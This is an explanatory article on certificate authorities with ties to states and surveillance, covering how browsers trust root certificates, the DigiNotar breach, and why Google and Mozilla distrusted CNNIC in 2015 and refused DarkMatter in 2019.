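# Certificate authorities tied to surveillance and intelligence interests

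## What does a certificate authority vouch for, and why would an intelligence service want one?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organization that signs certificates, small files that record which cryptographic key belongs to which website or email address. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of CAs whose signatures they accept, and almost every encrypted connection on the web depends on that list. Most CAs are companies, but some are government bodies or non-profits. Between 2015 and 2022, browser makers stopped trusting, or refused to trust, three CAs with ties to a state or to the surveillance trade: CNNIC, which belongs to the Chinese state's internet administration; DarkMatter, which journalists linked to a United Arab Emirates hacking program; and TrustCor, which researchers linked to a spyware maker.

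Before a certificate authority (CA) issues a certificate for a website, it is supposed to check that the applicant controls the domain name, as Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla explains in *Beware of Applications Misusing Root Stores*. It does not vouch for the applicant's honesty. The check can be light. In *Certified Lies* (2010), Soghoian and Stamm put the price of a basic certificate at under $15 and noted that the applicant typically only had to answer an email sent to the address in the public register of domain owners.

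### How a browser decides that a site is genuine

A website holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and hands out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the other side holds the private one. The difficulty is knowing whose public key it is, since an eavesdropper in the middle could hand over a key of his own. A certificate is meant to prevent this substitution: it binds the domain name to the public key, and a third party signs it. Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou (2022), in *Certificate Root Stores*, describe the check that follows, which runs roughly like this:

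1. The browser contacts the site. The site sends its certificate, usually along with the certificate of the CA that signed it.
2. The browser checks that the certificate lists the right domain name and has not expired.
3. The signer is usually an intermediate, meaning a CA that holds its power to sign from another CA. The browser checks the intermediate's signature, then the signature on the intermediate's own certificate, and so on up the chain until it reaches a certificate already stored on the device. This one is a root certificate. Its owner signed it itself, and the browser accepts it without further proof.
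4. The site proves that it holds the private key matching its certificate. The two sides agree on keys for the session and the page loads.

The browser shows a warning page if the chain doesn't end at a stored root. For decades, browsers showed a padlock when it did. In May 2023, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* that it was replacing Chrome's padlock with a settings symbol. By then, over 95 percent of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows used encryption, TechSpot reported, and only 11 percent of people in a 2021 survey understood what the lock meant.

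### Who keeps the lists

The stored list of roots is called a root store, and the team and rules behind it are a root program. Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft run the four most important root programs. No technical standard governs how they choose CAs. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), Google reserves the right to add or remove any CA at its "sole discretion". Safari and Apple's devices use Apple's list, while Windows and the Edge browser use Microsoft's. Chrome used to rely on its operating system's list, but now uses Google's own everywhere except on iPhones and iPads, where Apple's rules forbid it.

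Mozilla's list is used well beyond Firefox and the Thunderbird mail program, because Mozilla publishes it in a free software library, Network Security Services (NSS), and other developers copy it. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) identified where 77 percent of the 200 most common client programs in a sample of web traffic got their roots. Nearly all traced back to Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. Android, the Linux distributions in the sample and NodeJS, a widely used platform for running server software, all drew on Mozilla's list.

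The copies are often poor. Ma and colleagues found some of them almost two years behind the original. Most could only switch a root on or off, whereas Mozilla can also distrust a CA in part. Debian and Ubuntu ended up trusting again some roots of the security company Symantec that Mozilla had partly distrusted. Wilson describes a worse mistake, which is possible because Mozilla's root file also lists certificates that Mozilla explicitly distrusts. A careless script that copies the whole file imports the CAs that Mozilla threw out. Mozilla's decisions therefore affect far more people than use Firefox, but they reach some of those people late or not at all.

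### Any authority can vouch for any site

In 2022 Purushothaman and colleagues counted 432 root certificates from 133 organizations in Microsoft's store, 159 from 59 organizations in Apple's, and 158 from 55 in Mozilla's. By default, each of these organizations can sign certificates for any website, including sites that have never dealt with it. Soghoian and Stamm gave the example of Bank of America, which at the time bought its certificate from the CA VeriSign. Nothing technical stopped GoDaddy, another CA, from issuing a certificate for the bank to somebody else, and browsers would have accepted it too.

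Some CAs are restricted in which websites they may certify. Microsoft's contracts oblige government CAs to certify only websites under their own government's domains, although Purushothaman and colleagues could not tell whether any software enforces this. Mozilla has written special limits for the Turkish government's CA into its code. But a CA without such limits can impersonate nearly any site, so a bank gains little from choosing its own CA carefully, because a careless or disloyal CA elsewhere on the list could still put its customers at risk.

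The list also doesn't show everyone who holds this power. An intermediate can sign for any site just as a root can, and users have no practical way to tell the difference. Some intermediates belong to outside organizations. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) calls these "externally-operated" CAs and holds the root's owner responsible for them. Even professionals find them hard to track, and trust can extend to them unintentionally. In August 2026 Google told the Japanese CA SECOM that a single certificate, which SECOM had issued from one of its roots to another, had extended Chrome's trust without authorization to intermediates run by a different organization, JPRS. SECOM's incident report in Mozilla's public bug tracker attributes this to a misunderstanding of the rules.

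### One interception, step by step

Suppose an agency wants to read the mail of a traveler who uses a foreign webmail service. The agency generates its own key pair. A CA in the traveler's browser's root store signs a certificate that binds the mail service's domain name to the agency's public key. The agency then puts a machine between her and the service, on her hotel's network or at the internet provider.

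When she opens her mail, this machine answers in place of the service and presents the false certificate. The browser follows the chain to a root in its store and finds the name correct and the dates valid. The machine can also prove that it holds the matching private key, because the agency made that key. No warning appears. She types her password, and the machine decrypts it, keeps a copy and passes it on to the real service over a second, quite ordinary connection. It reads the replies on their way back. Even a user who opened the certificate and studied it would learn little, since she would find the name of a recognized CA that has signed a great many legitimate certificates. (Chrome now also requires proof that a certificate from a CA on its list has gone into public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency, so a forgery that passes in Chrome should leave a public trace.)

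An agency can't use the certificate to intercept traffic unless it is also on the path between the browser and the site. *User Profiles* (2025), a study of attacks through browsers' settings files, gives the same two conditions: the browser has to trust the CA, and the traffic has to reach the interceptor. A CA never sees the traffic of the sites it certifies, so the agency has to get onto the path another way. It can control or coerce a network, or forge answers from the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns site names into network addresses. A state can usually do this inside its own borders, but it is harder elsewhere.

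The agency also does not get the site's own private key, which the site keeps to itself and the CA does not control. Traffic the agency recorded earlier therefore stays unreadable, because the false certificate contains a different key. But an interceptor who captures a login cookie, the token that identifies a signed-in user to the site, can enter the user's mailbox, read years of stored messages, and reset the user's passwords on other services.

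A government that can order a company to hand over data often has no need for a false certificate. Soghoian and Stamm worked through a set of hypothetical cases, and in the domestic ones the certificate is mostly pointless, because an American agency interested in an American's Citibank account can get a court order against Citibank. In their best case for an attack, an American executive reads her Google mail in a Finnish hotel. The Finnish authorities have legal power over the local network and a Finnish CA, but not over Google. A CA is therefore most useful to a service whose targets keep their data with a company abroad, out of its legal reach. Secrecy can be a reason too. In another of the cases, American authorities want a visiting Chinese executive's bank records and would rather not alert Beijing by asking for them.

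### Breaking in: DigiNotar

An agency, or anyone else, can get a false certificate by breaking into a CA, legally compelling one, or owning or influencing one. The best-documented break-in was at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA founded in 1998 as a collaboration with notaries. DigiNotar also issued certificates for the Dutch government. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in and wrote its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), for the Dutch interior ministry.

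The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on June 17, 2011, reached the segment with the signing servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew of, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. It had missed one that covered all of Google's subdomains. Somebody used that certificate against people in Iran for weeks, until its contents became public on August 28.

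Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and called the list incomplete. The intruder had controlled all eight signing servers, which also held the logs, and had tampered with the logs, so a log with no signs of misuse could not rule it out. An earlier interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), listed the names on the certificates, including Google, Skype, Facebook, Twitter, Yahoo, the anonymity network Tor, the CIA, Mossad and several Iranian sites.

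The number of victims is estimated from the validity checks that many browsers send to the CA that issued a certificate, in this case DigiNotar. Fox-IT counted 298,140 distinct network addresses that had sent checks for the false Google certificate, 95 percent of them in Iran. (The interim report had put the Iranian share above 99 percent.) In the sample that investigators inspected, most of the addresses outside Iran were relays of the kind people use to hide their location. The usual summary of "300,000 users" is imprecise because several people can share one address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent checks. The attacker most likely intercepted traffic by planting forged answers in DNS servers. Several traces pointed to a perpetrator in Iran, but they did not establish who the perpetrator worked for.

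As far as the public record shows, the operation came to light when Chrome showed a warning to an Iranian user, who posted about it on a Google forum. Google, which makes Chrome, also ran the site under attack. An outside auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Microsoft, Mozilla and Google removed DigiNotar from their products, and the company filed for bankruptcy that September, SecurityWeek reported.

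### Compelling and owning

Instead of breaking into a CA, a government agency may be able to use a court order or other legal process to make a domestic one sign a false certificate. Soghoian and Stamm called this the "compelled certificate creation attack." The CA already has all the equipment and only has to skip the identity check. Soghoian and Stamm thought an agency would more likely demand an intermediate certificate, because it could then sign as many false certificates as it liked without the CA's further help or knowledge.

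The paper states that its authors had no direct evidence of such an attack. They inferred the danger from the breadth of surveillance law and from interception equipment already on sale, including a device by the American firm Packet Forensics. They assumed that a CA could not refuse a lawful order, but they doubted that an American order of this kind would be lawful, since it would force a company to lie about the one thing it exists to certify. Their argument establishes that states could carry out such attacks, but not how often any have occurred.

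A state might want a CA that is not visibly its own. Many governments run CAs openly, and Purushothaman and colleagues found 61 government root certificates in Microsoft's store, 11 in Apple's and 9 in Mozilla's. Soghoian and Stamm thought these CAs were a poor tool for spying, for two reasons. Many states, including Britain and Israel at the time, had no CA in the major stores. A CA also cannot deny its signature afterwards, so anyone who found a false certificate from the Spanish government's CA could trace it to that government. A private company with an undisclosed connection to an intelligence service would solve both problems. The signature would lead only to the company, and there would be no court order for anyone to resist or leak.

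Ownership is also harder to see than a break-in or a court order. The count of government roots is given as a minimum because it leaves out firms such as Deutsche Telekom, about 32 percent of which belonged to the German state. As a remedy, Soghoian and Stamm built CertLock, a browser add-on that warned users when a site's certificate suddenly came from a CA in a different country. The warning helps only if the country on the certificate matches the country of the people who control the CA.

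Commercial interests ordinarily restrain a CA from issuing false certificates. Soghoian and Stamm reasoned that GoDaddy would not knowingly sign a false certificate for a bank because it would face lawsuits, a ruined reputation and removal from the browsers, which would end its certificate business. This is a good argument about a company that depends on selling certificates, but it is much weaker when the owners would give up that business for one successful interception.

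## Why did Google and Mozilla stop trusting CNNIC in 2015?

In March 2015 Google discovered that CNNIC, the China Internet Network Information Center, had given an Egyptian company an intermediate certificate that could sign certificates for any website. The company put it in a device that intercepted traffic on the company's own network and produced false certificates for Google's sites. Within two weeks Google and Mozilla had decided to stop trusting CNNIC. They objected to how carelessly CNNIC had given out signing authority. Neither accused it of spying for the Chinese state, although many Chinese users had feared such spying since Firefox began trusting CNNIC five years earlier.

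### The dispute over admitting CNNIC

CNNIC runs the registry for .cn, China's national domain. In February 2009 a CNNIC employee, Liu Yan, asked Mozilla to include its root certificate (*Add China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) CA Root Certificate*). Kathleen Wilson, who handled the request for Mozilla, asked whether CNNIC was a Chinese government organization. Liu said that it was not, and that it mainly registered domain names. In her assessment later that year, Wilson described CNNIC as the state network information center of China. She noted that it took orders from the Ministry of Information Industry, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran its administration.

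Mozilla knew about CNNIC's tie to the Chinese state when it approved CNNIC's request to become a trusted certificate authority, but its policy did not treat that tie as a reason to refuse. The policy required a certificate authority to offer a service relevant to Mozilla's users, check who controlled each domain and pass an outside audit. CNNIC met those requirements, with Ernst & Young as its auditor.

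Edge (2010), in *Mozilla and CNNIC*, recounted that the public discussion of CNNIC's request ran from October 13 to 22, 2009, and raised a few technical points, which CNNIC fixed. The protests began only on January 27, 2010, after the root had gone into Firefox. Dozens of people then wrote on the closed request and in Mozilla's policy newsgroup. In *Please remove CNNIC CA root certificate from NSS*, the user thomas92911 asked Mozilla to remove the root, arguing that "CNNIC is an evil organization."

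Part of the delay was due to censorship. Several objectors wrote that the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, had kept them out of the newsgroup where Mozilla held its discussion, though one later found that he could get in over an encrypted connection. When CNNIC applied for a second root, a commenter in Mozilla's *Add CNNIC EV root certificate* asked what Mozilla would do to make the discussion truly public this time.

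The objectors had a good deal of evidence about who controlled CNNIC and what it had done in the past, but none about its certificates. They quoted CNNIC's own website saying that it took orders from the ministry. They accused it of spreading a browser tool that installed itself without asking and resisted removal. One cited the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360, whose customers reportedly removed CNNIC's software more than two million times a week. Others blamed CNNIC for shutting off the domains of independent websites. Triplett's *Mozilla Accepts Chinese CNNIC Root CA Certificate* also mentioned claims that someone had already intercepted traffic in China using an intermediate certificate issued to CNNIC by another CA, Entrust, but the objectors gave Mozilla no certificate to prove it.

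Johnathan Nightingale of Mozilla asked anyone who wanted CNNIC removed to produce a certificate, signed by CNNIC, that impersonated somebody else's site. CNNIC had complied with Mozilla's policy, he wrote, and Mozilla had never promised that its choice of CAs could protect people from malicious governments. But Mozilla might well withdraw trust from any CA that took part in interception, whatever its government ties. He thought his request reasonable because an interceptor has to send the false certificate to the victim's browser, where the victim can save it. He saw no use in asking CNNIC for assurances, since government pressure would override them.

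Edge largely agreed. Mozilla already accepted CAs tied to other governments, including Japan's and Taiwan's, and nobody had called for VeriSign's removal when it redirected DNS queries in breach of the technical standard. *Mozilla Debates Whether to Trust Chinese CA*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reported a similar defense, that any CA could forge a certificate and so people might be singling out CNNIC because it was Chinese.

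Nightingale's test would work well against mass interception, where someone eventually looks at the certificate, but it is much weaker against targeted interception, which the objectors feared most. A reader replied to Edge that an intelligence service targeting a few dissidents could send the false certificate only to their addresses and would probably never get caught. One objector in the removal thread compared Mozilla to a bank that hires a man who has robbed armored cars because he has not yet robbed a bank. Mozilla closed the removal request as incomplete and offered to reopen it if someone produced specific evidence. It later added CNNIC's second root too, which Wilson requested in *Add CNNIC EV root certificate to NSS* after the usual assessment.

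### A test certificate in a firewall

The Egyptian company was MCS Holdings, or Mideast Communication Systems. It planned to run its own intermediate certificate authority under CNNIC's root, and CNNIC signed an intermediate certificate for it to practice with. According to Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC*, the certificate was labeled as a test and was valid for 23 days, until April 3, 2015. (In its first notice, Mozilla had given the period as two weeks.) The certificate did not limit the domains it could be used to sign for. Only the contract forbade MCS to issue certificates for domains it did not own or control.

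MCS put the private key in a firewall that could intercept encrypted traffic. Companies use such firewalls to inspect what their employees send and receive, and the firewall creates a certificate on the spot for each site an employee visits. Normally this works only after the company has set its own computers to trust the firewall. MCS could skip that step because browsers everywhere already trusted certificates issued under CNNIC's intermediate. When someone on MCS's network went online, the firewall automatically produced certificates for the sites they visited, including Google's.

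Google learned of these certificates on Friday, March 20. Langley (2015) announced this three days later in *Maintaining digital certificate security* but did not explain how Google found out. Chrome on desktop computers and recent versions of Firefox would have rejected the false Google certificates because they had a built-in record of the keys to expect from Google's sites, a safeguard called key pinning. Other browsers would have accepted them, and Langley thought that false certificates for other sites probably existed too. Google blocked the intermediate in Chrome and alerted CNNIC and the other browser makers. CNNIC revoked the intermediate.

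CNNIC explained on March 22 that MCS had agreed to sign only for domains it had registered. MCS told Mozilla that it had wanted to run some tests before building a secure system for a longer-lived intermediate. MCS said CNNIC had given it no instructions on how to store the key, so it used what it considered its most secure machine, a firewall with an interception function. Virus Bulletin's *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* (2015) was scornful of MCS's investigation of itself, which opened with self-praise, but Langley found that CNNIC's account fitted the facts. If MCS's version is true, CNNIC gave a company the power to impersonate any site on the web without telling it how to protect the key.

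The known damage was small. Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one CNNIC Intermediate Certificate* described the interception as limited to MCS's internal network, and Google saw no indication of abuse. After a joint investigation, Google and CNNIC believed that nobody had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network. Neither Google nor Mozilla reported any sign that the Chinese government was involved in the interception or that anyone had aimed it at people in China.

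*TLS certificate blunder revisited*, from the security company Sophos, pointed out that anyone who got into the firewall could have stolen the key and signed certificates for any site. Sophos compared the case to drunk driving, which is an offense even if the driver doesn't hit anything.

### What Mozilla held against CNNIC

Every CA has to publish a practice statement describing how it issues certificates and guards its keys. Mozilla relies partly on this document when deciding whether to admit a CA, and calls it the CA's covenant with the community. CNNIC's statement contained no procedure for giving an intermediate to an outside company, and it prohibited using the certificates CNNIC issued to sign other certificates. It also barred CNNIC from entrusting the keys of its root and intermediates to another agency, though Mozilla conceded that this might refer only to the keys described in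 the document. CNNIC answered that the MCS certificate was just for testing and that it had meant to make the necessary changes to the statement at its next audit, in April 2015.

CNNIC had also broken Mozilla's policy. Since May 2014 at the latest, a CA had to do one of two things with every intermediate: build technical limits into it, so that it could not harm the wider web, or disclose it publicly and have it audited. CNNIC did neither. It should also have inspected the place where MCS would keep the key, made sure that MCS generated the key securely, and seen to it that MCS had a practice statement of its own. It did none of this either. (An audit might well have missed the certificate, Mozilla added, given how short its life was.)

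CNNIC argued that its contract with MCS was enough protection for a test certificate. This is a poor argument, because browsers accept a test certificate from a trusted root like any other certificate, regardless of any contract. MCS also broke the contract within days of getting the certificate.

Nor could CNNIC plead ignorance of the rules, since Mozilla had questioned all its CAs about intermediates four times:

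- In February 2012 Mozilla warned that it might remove the root of any CA whose subordinate intercepted traffic. CNNIC replied that it had never issued an intermediate to a third party.
- In January 2013 Mozilla asked CAs to search their records instead of relying on what their policies prescribed. CNNIC reported that it had done so and had found no intermediate that browsers should not trust.
- In July 2013 CNNIC confirmed its understanding that deliberate misissuance could cost it all its certificates in Mozilla's products.
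- In May 2014 it listed three subordinate CAs, all of which it ran itself, and declared that every intermediate was either disclosed or technically limited.

All these answers may have been true when CNNIC gave them, because the MCS certificate dates only from March 2015. They prove that CNNIC knew the rules, which is all Mozilla claimed.

Mozilla's policy allows removal for "ongoing or egregious practices", and it judged CNNIC's conduct egregious. It considered CNNIC's breach of its own practice statement especially serious. By 2015 CNNIC answered to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state's internet regulator. Mozilla mentioned this once in its report, when introducing CNNIC, and did not base any argument on it.

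The people who had protested in 2010 felt vindicated, and several returned to the old threads to say so. They had predicted that CNNIC would forge certificates for the Chinese government. The 2015 incident instead revealed negligence toward a foreign customer, which is a good reason to distrust a CA but is not evidence for their theory. One commenter in the removal thread suspected CNNIC's motives and wanted it removed, but said Mozilla could not be expected to act on speculation. Another replied that Mozilla is not a court and develops Firefox for its users, so it owes a CA no presumption of innocence. The press-freedom group CPJ (2015) recalled that CNNIC's closeness to the government and the military had always made technologists suspicious. Mozilla no longer needed to settle these arguments about what it should have done in 2010, because by 2015 CNNIC's conduct gave it sufficient grounds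 to stop trusting the CA.

### Three earlier cases with milder endings

CNNIC was not the first CA on Mozilla's list whose intermediate had ended up in an interception device. In its report Mozilla compared the case with three others:

| CA | What happened | What Mozilla did |
|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, a commercial CA (February 2012) | It knowingly gave a company two unlimited intermediates for intercepting traffic on the company's own network. | Blocked both certificates and warned all CAs. Took no action against Trustwave. |
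| TurkTrust, a commercial CA (January 2013) | It issued intermediates by mistake when it meant to issue ordinary website certificates. One later served for interception. | Blocked two certificates. Put TurkTrust's request for a new root on hold for about five months, during an extra audit. |
| ANSSI, the French government's CA (December 2013) | It gave an intermediate to another part of the government, which made a further one and loaded it into a firewall to block websites it considered unsafe. | Blocked the certificate. Limited ANSSI's roots to .fr and the domains of 12 French overseas territories. |

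Mozilla called CNNIC's violations more severe than these. The difference is clearest with TurkTrust, which had made an error, whereas CNNIC issued its intermediate certificate on purpose.

It is harder to explain why CNNIC was treated more harshly than Trustwave. Mozilla noted that Trustwave issued its certificates for interception, while CNNIC's contract forbade it, so Trustwave's intent was plainly worse. The better reason is that CNNIC had fair warning. In February 2012, Mozilla responded to the Trustwave affair with a letter giving all CAs about two months to find and revoke such intermediates. CNNIC issued its own three years later, after acknowledging the rules in writing. Mozilla did not give this reason where it compared the two cases, but CNNIC's replies, listed in the same report, support it.

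Timing does not distinguish CNNIC's case from ANSSI's, because ANSSI had received the same warnings. In the ANSSI case, a government body deliberately intercepted traffic. Trend Micro's *Microsoft Windows Unauthorized Digital Certificates Spoofing Vulnerability* (2015) identifies that body as the French Treasury. Mozilla pointed out that ANSSI's certificate had stayed within one organization, while CNNIC's went to a different one. This makes little difference to the person whose traffic passes through the firewall, but it matters more for control. ANSSI revoked and destroyed the offending intermediate as soon as it found out, while CNNIC had only a contract with a company it had never inspected. CNNIC also broke the rules itself in 2015, whereas in France a subordinate had broken them without ANSSI's knowledge.

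These differences justify a harsher response to CNNIC, but they do not explain why the response took the form it did. The industry group PKI Consortium (2015) reported that some participants in the public debate wanted a milder one. They suggested withdrawing the special status that browsers gave CNNIC's extended-validation certificates, or limiting its roots to certain domains such as .cn. Limiting the roots would have followed the French precedent and made a CNNIC certificate for a Google address useless. Mozilla did not explain in its report why it did not choose this option.

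Mozilla also listed examples of egregious practice, and two of them, about unlimited intermediate certificates for outside companies, match CNNIC's case almost exactly. Because these examples appear in the same report that judged CNNIC, they do not show that Mozilla had set this standard beforehand. Mozilla did say it could respond the same way to any other CA in the same situation.

### What the browser makers did

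If Google or Mozilla had simply deleted CNNIC's roots, every site with a CNNIC certificate would have triggered a warning. Sophos feared that users who suddenly saw warnings on major sites would learn to click past them. Both companies therefore treated CNNIC's existing certificates differently from future ones, though they used different methods.

Google announced on April 1 that its products would no longer recognize CNNIC's roots. For a limited time, Chrome would still accept the certificates that CNNIC had already issued, using a published list. *Whitelist CNNIC certs* (Sleevi, 2015) added that list to Chrome's code within days. Google invited CNNIC to reapply once it had suitable controls, and CNNIC was to enter all its certificates in Certificate Transparency logs before reapplying.

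A day later, Mozilla decided to keep the roots in its store but have Firefox reject any CNNIC certificate whose validity period began on or after April 1, 2015. CNNIC could have bypassed this rule by backdating certificates, because the CA writes the start date itself and Firefox could not verify when a certificate was actually signed. For example, Firefox would have accepted a certificate signed in June but dated March.

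Mozilla acknowledged that its plan relied on accurate dates from CNNIC. As a check, it asked CNNIC for a complete list of its valid certificates, which Mozilla would publish. If anyone later found a certificate dated before the cutoff but missing from the list, Mozilla could take further action. But this would catch a backdated certificate only after CNNIC had put it to use, and only if somebody noticed. Nightingale's test in 2010 had the same weakness.

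Mozilla soon closed most of the gap. After CNNIC delivered its list, *Restrict CNNIC to a whitelist*, by the Mozilla developer rbarnes, proposed that Firefox accept only the certificates on it, and Firefox did so from version 39. Firefox would now reject any certificate that CNNIC signed after handing over the list, even if CNNIC backdated it. Mozilla still depended on CNNIC's honesty up to that moment, since CNNIC had drawn up the list itself.

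Microsoft did much less than Google and Mozilla. Its *Improperly Issued Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* announced that Windows would stop trusting the MCS intermediate, but Windows continued to trust CNNIC's root. Threatpost's *Apple Leaves CNNIC Root in iOS, OSX Certificate Trust Lists* reported that Apple's major updates in April kept the root and that Apple had made no public statement. On June 30, Apple (2015) announced in the security notes for a new version of iOS that it would trust only some of the certificates CNNIC had issued before the incident.

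That brought Apple close to the position of Google and Mozilla. GreatFire, which campaigns against Chinese censorship and had called for CNNIC's removal since 2013, complained in *Apple blocked CNNIC CA months after MITM attacks* about how quietly Apple had acted. CIO's *Apple releases tons of security updates for recent flaws and exploits* suggested that business interests in China had made Apple and Microsoft hesitate, which is possible but is a guess. A site that bought a new CNNIC certificate later that year would have loaded normally in Microsoft's browser but triggered a warning in Firefox.

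### CNNIC's protest and the end of its roots

CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" and urged Google to consider users' rights and interests. It also assured its existing customers that they would not suffer. CNNIC had not replied separately to Mozilla when SecurityWeek published *Mozilla Bans New Certificates Issued by CNNIC*. Many Chinese technologists sided with the browser makers, according to Global Voices' *In Conflict with China's Internet Security Regulator, Chinese Techies Side with Google* (2015). Most of the 96 comments under Mozilla's first notice demanded that CNNIC be removed entirely, and several linked to the 2010 threads.

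Mozilla set conditions for trusting CNNIC again. CNNIC had to list the changes it had made, improve and document how it authorized intermediate certificates, and have its auditor confirm both the changes and its compliance with the industry's rules. It could apply from April 1, 2016. If Mozilla rejected the application, it would remove CNNIC's root certificates.

CNNIC did apply, and An Yin answered Mozilla's first questions in *Add China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) CA root certificate(s)*, declaring that CNNIC let no outside organization run a subordinate CA. Mozilla's reviewers found technical errors in the root certificate, which CNNIC planned to fix by making a new one. They also asked CNNIC to assess itself against the industry's rules. CNNIC never submitted the assessment, and Wilson eventually closed the application for lack of response.

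Chrome dropped its temporary whitelist of CNNIC certificates at the end of 2016, which Sleevi described in *Remove the CNNIC whitelist* as "fully distrusting CNNIC". At Mozilla, keeler calculated in *remove CNNIC whitelist* that only 41 certificates on Firefox's whitelist would still be useful. Kathleen Wilson proposed removing both old CNNIC roots, and Mozilla did so but never ruled on whether CNNIC had reformed. Firefox 57 shipped without the whitelist.

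## Why did Mozilla refuse DarkMatter with no direct evidence of misused certificates?

In 2019 Mozilla refused DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in Abu Dhabi, after news organizations reported that it ran a hacking operation for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with human rights activists and journalists among the targets. Mozilla considered the reports credible and concluded that DarkMatter posed too great a risk to Firefox users to hold the power to impersonate websites, even if it had never abused that power. Nobody had a false certificate from DarkMatter, but Mozilla no longer applied the test it had used in 2010, when it asked CNNIC's critics to produce a false certificate and kept CNNIC in Firefox because they had none.

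### What DarkMatter had and what it wanted

Wayne Thayer, who managed Mozilla's root program, brought the matter to Mozilla's public policy list on February 22, 2019, in *DarkMatter Concerns* (Thayer, 2019). He asked whether Firefox should block the intermediate certificates DarkMatter already held, and whether Mozilla should then also reject DarkMatter's application for its own roots.

*Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020) dates the application to December 28, 2017. Two of the four roots it covered bore DarkMatter's name. The other two, called UAE Global Root, were for the UAE's national certificate system, which DarkMatter operated.

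DarkMatter could already issue certificates that Firefox accepted without these roots, because QuoVadis, a CA that DigiCert had recently bought, had signed intermediates for it. QuoVadis tried to restrict the first intermediates, from 2016, to sites under the Emirati domain .ae, but replaced them a year later with unrestricted ones. Scott Rea, who ran DarkMatter's certificate business, explained in Thayer's discussion that many organizations in the UAE use .com or .org addresses. QuoVadis operated the intermediates until November 2017, when it handed them over to DarkMatter. From then on, DarkMatter could sign a certificate for any website on its own. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla noted that a root would give it no more power than that.

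### Project Raven

Reuters published its investigation on January 30, 2019. According to the passages that Rescorla quotes, an American contractor had recruited Lori Stroud to help the Emirati government start a hacking program, Project Raven, which the government moved to DarkMatter in 2016. Stroud and other Americans in the program said they later saw it target fellow Americans. Program documents seen by Reuters showed that by June 2017 the operatives had broken into Nadia Mansoor's phone using Karma, an iPhone hacking tool. Her husband, the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, received a ten-year sentence in a secret trial that year.

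The Intercept reported in 2016 that DarkMatter looked for software flaws it could use to install malware. The Intercept's sources said the company could take over a nearby phone and alter or block whatever the phone sent. None of this involved certificates, and Thayer acknowledged at the outset that Mozilla knew of no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused any.

SecurityWeek's *Mozilla May Reject UAE Firm’s Root Inclusion Request* reported that the Reuters article reached Mozilla when somebody posted a link to it under DarkMatter's application. DarkMatter said Mozilla had completed its policy and technical reviews of the roots in January 2019.

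### Why Mozilla thought the risk too great

On July 9, after more than four months of discussion, Thayer recommended blocking DarkMatter's six intermediates and refusing the roots. He relied on four articles published between 2016 and 2019 by three news organizations, two of them from The Intercept. DigitalTrust, an affiliate that was taking over DarkMatter's certificate business, objected that the press had been repeating a single false claim for years. But Reuters had internal documents and a named former member of the program, so its report did more than repeat the 2016 article.

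Thayer no longer cited one of his original sources, a blog post by a man who claimed that Emirati intelligence had tried to hire him. Benjamin Gabriel, DarkMatter's general counsel, had disputed the post with specific claims that others could check. Gabriel wrote that DarkMatter had never made the man an offer, had never employed the people the man named, and had no office where the man said they had interviewed him.

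Some participants thought DarkMatter's answers were themselves a reason to refuse it. Alex Gaynor, writing from Mozilla but in a personal capacity, argued that lying is incompatible with being a CA, since users have to take a CA at its word. Rea had assured the list that DarkMatter did only "defensive" work and had never run any other kind of operation against anyone. Hanno Böck replied that either this or the Reuters story had to be false. Jonathan Rudenberg pointed out that DarkMatter's chief executive had called the reports misleading in a letter without directly denying them, and that "defensive" has no fixed meaning.

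Gabriel went further, writing that DarkMatter did not do the things Reuters described and that the events in the articles happened before the company existed. But Reuters placed the hacking of Nadia Mansoor's phone after the program had moved to DarkMatter. Rea may have been sincere, since former Raven operatives said that many DarkMatter executives knew nothing of the program, according to My TechDecisions. If he was one of them, his assurance meant little, because his colleagues had hidden the program from him.

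Kathleen Wilson agreed with Thayer a week after his recommendation. She adopted another participant's comparison of Mozilla to someone asked to guarantee a large loan, who should refuse unless he is very sure of the borrower, because he has no recourse if the borrower stops paying. Wilson regretted not having thought of CNNIC this way. She had approved its roots despite what she now called credible reports of surveillance, because those reports had no bearing on Mozilla's written requirements.

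CNNIC is a weaker precedent than Wilson suggested, because its offense in 2015 was carelessness, not the spying its critics had feared.

The loan comparison is the better argument because it does not depend on misuse being likely. Thayer had written in February that it was, but a year later the committee that heard DarkMatter's appeal claimed only that deliberate misissuance by a company engaged in hacking did not seem implausible. The evidence supports this weaker claim much better. A company that breaks into phones will not necessarily forge certificates too, and with a tool like Karma it has less need to. But a guarantor can decline a loan that will probably be repaid if he would lose a great deal on a default and gain nothing by agreeing.

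Mozilla's users had little to gain from DarkMatter's inclusion. Thayer observed that the root store already contained plenty of CAs, so Mozilla had no good reason to take a risk on one it lacked confidence in. Gabriel argued that people in the UAE had no local provider. Ryan Sleevi, who had written the code for Chrome's CNNIC whitelist, asked him what protection they were missing, since a CA anywhere can certify an Emirati website. Mozilla was not entirely consistent about whether such benefits counted. In March Wilson proposed to weigh them against the risk, but in July Thayer noted that Mozilla had removed benefits from its policy the year before and now considered only risk.

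### The arguments for admitting it

DarkMatter had passed two rounds of WebTrust audits, the yearly outside inspections that browser makers require of CAs. It said it had entered all its public website certificates in the Certificate Transparency logs, some of them before any browser required this. One participant in Thayer's discussion asked whether Mozilla now made decisions by crystal ball. He thought the admission rules existed to keep the process objective, and added that other CAs in the store had far from spotless records.

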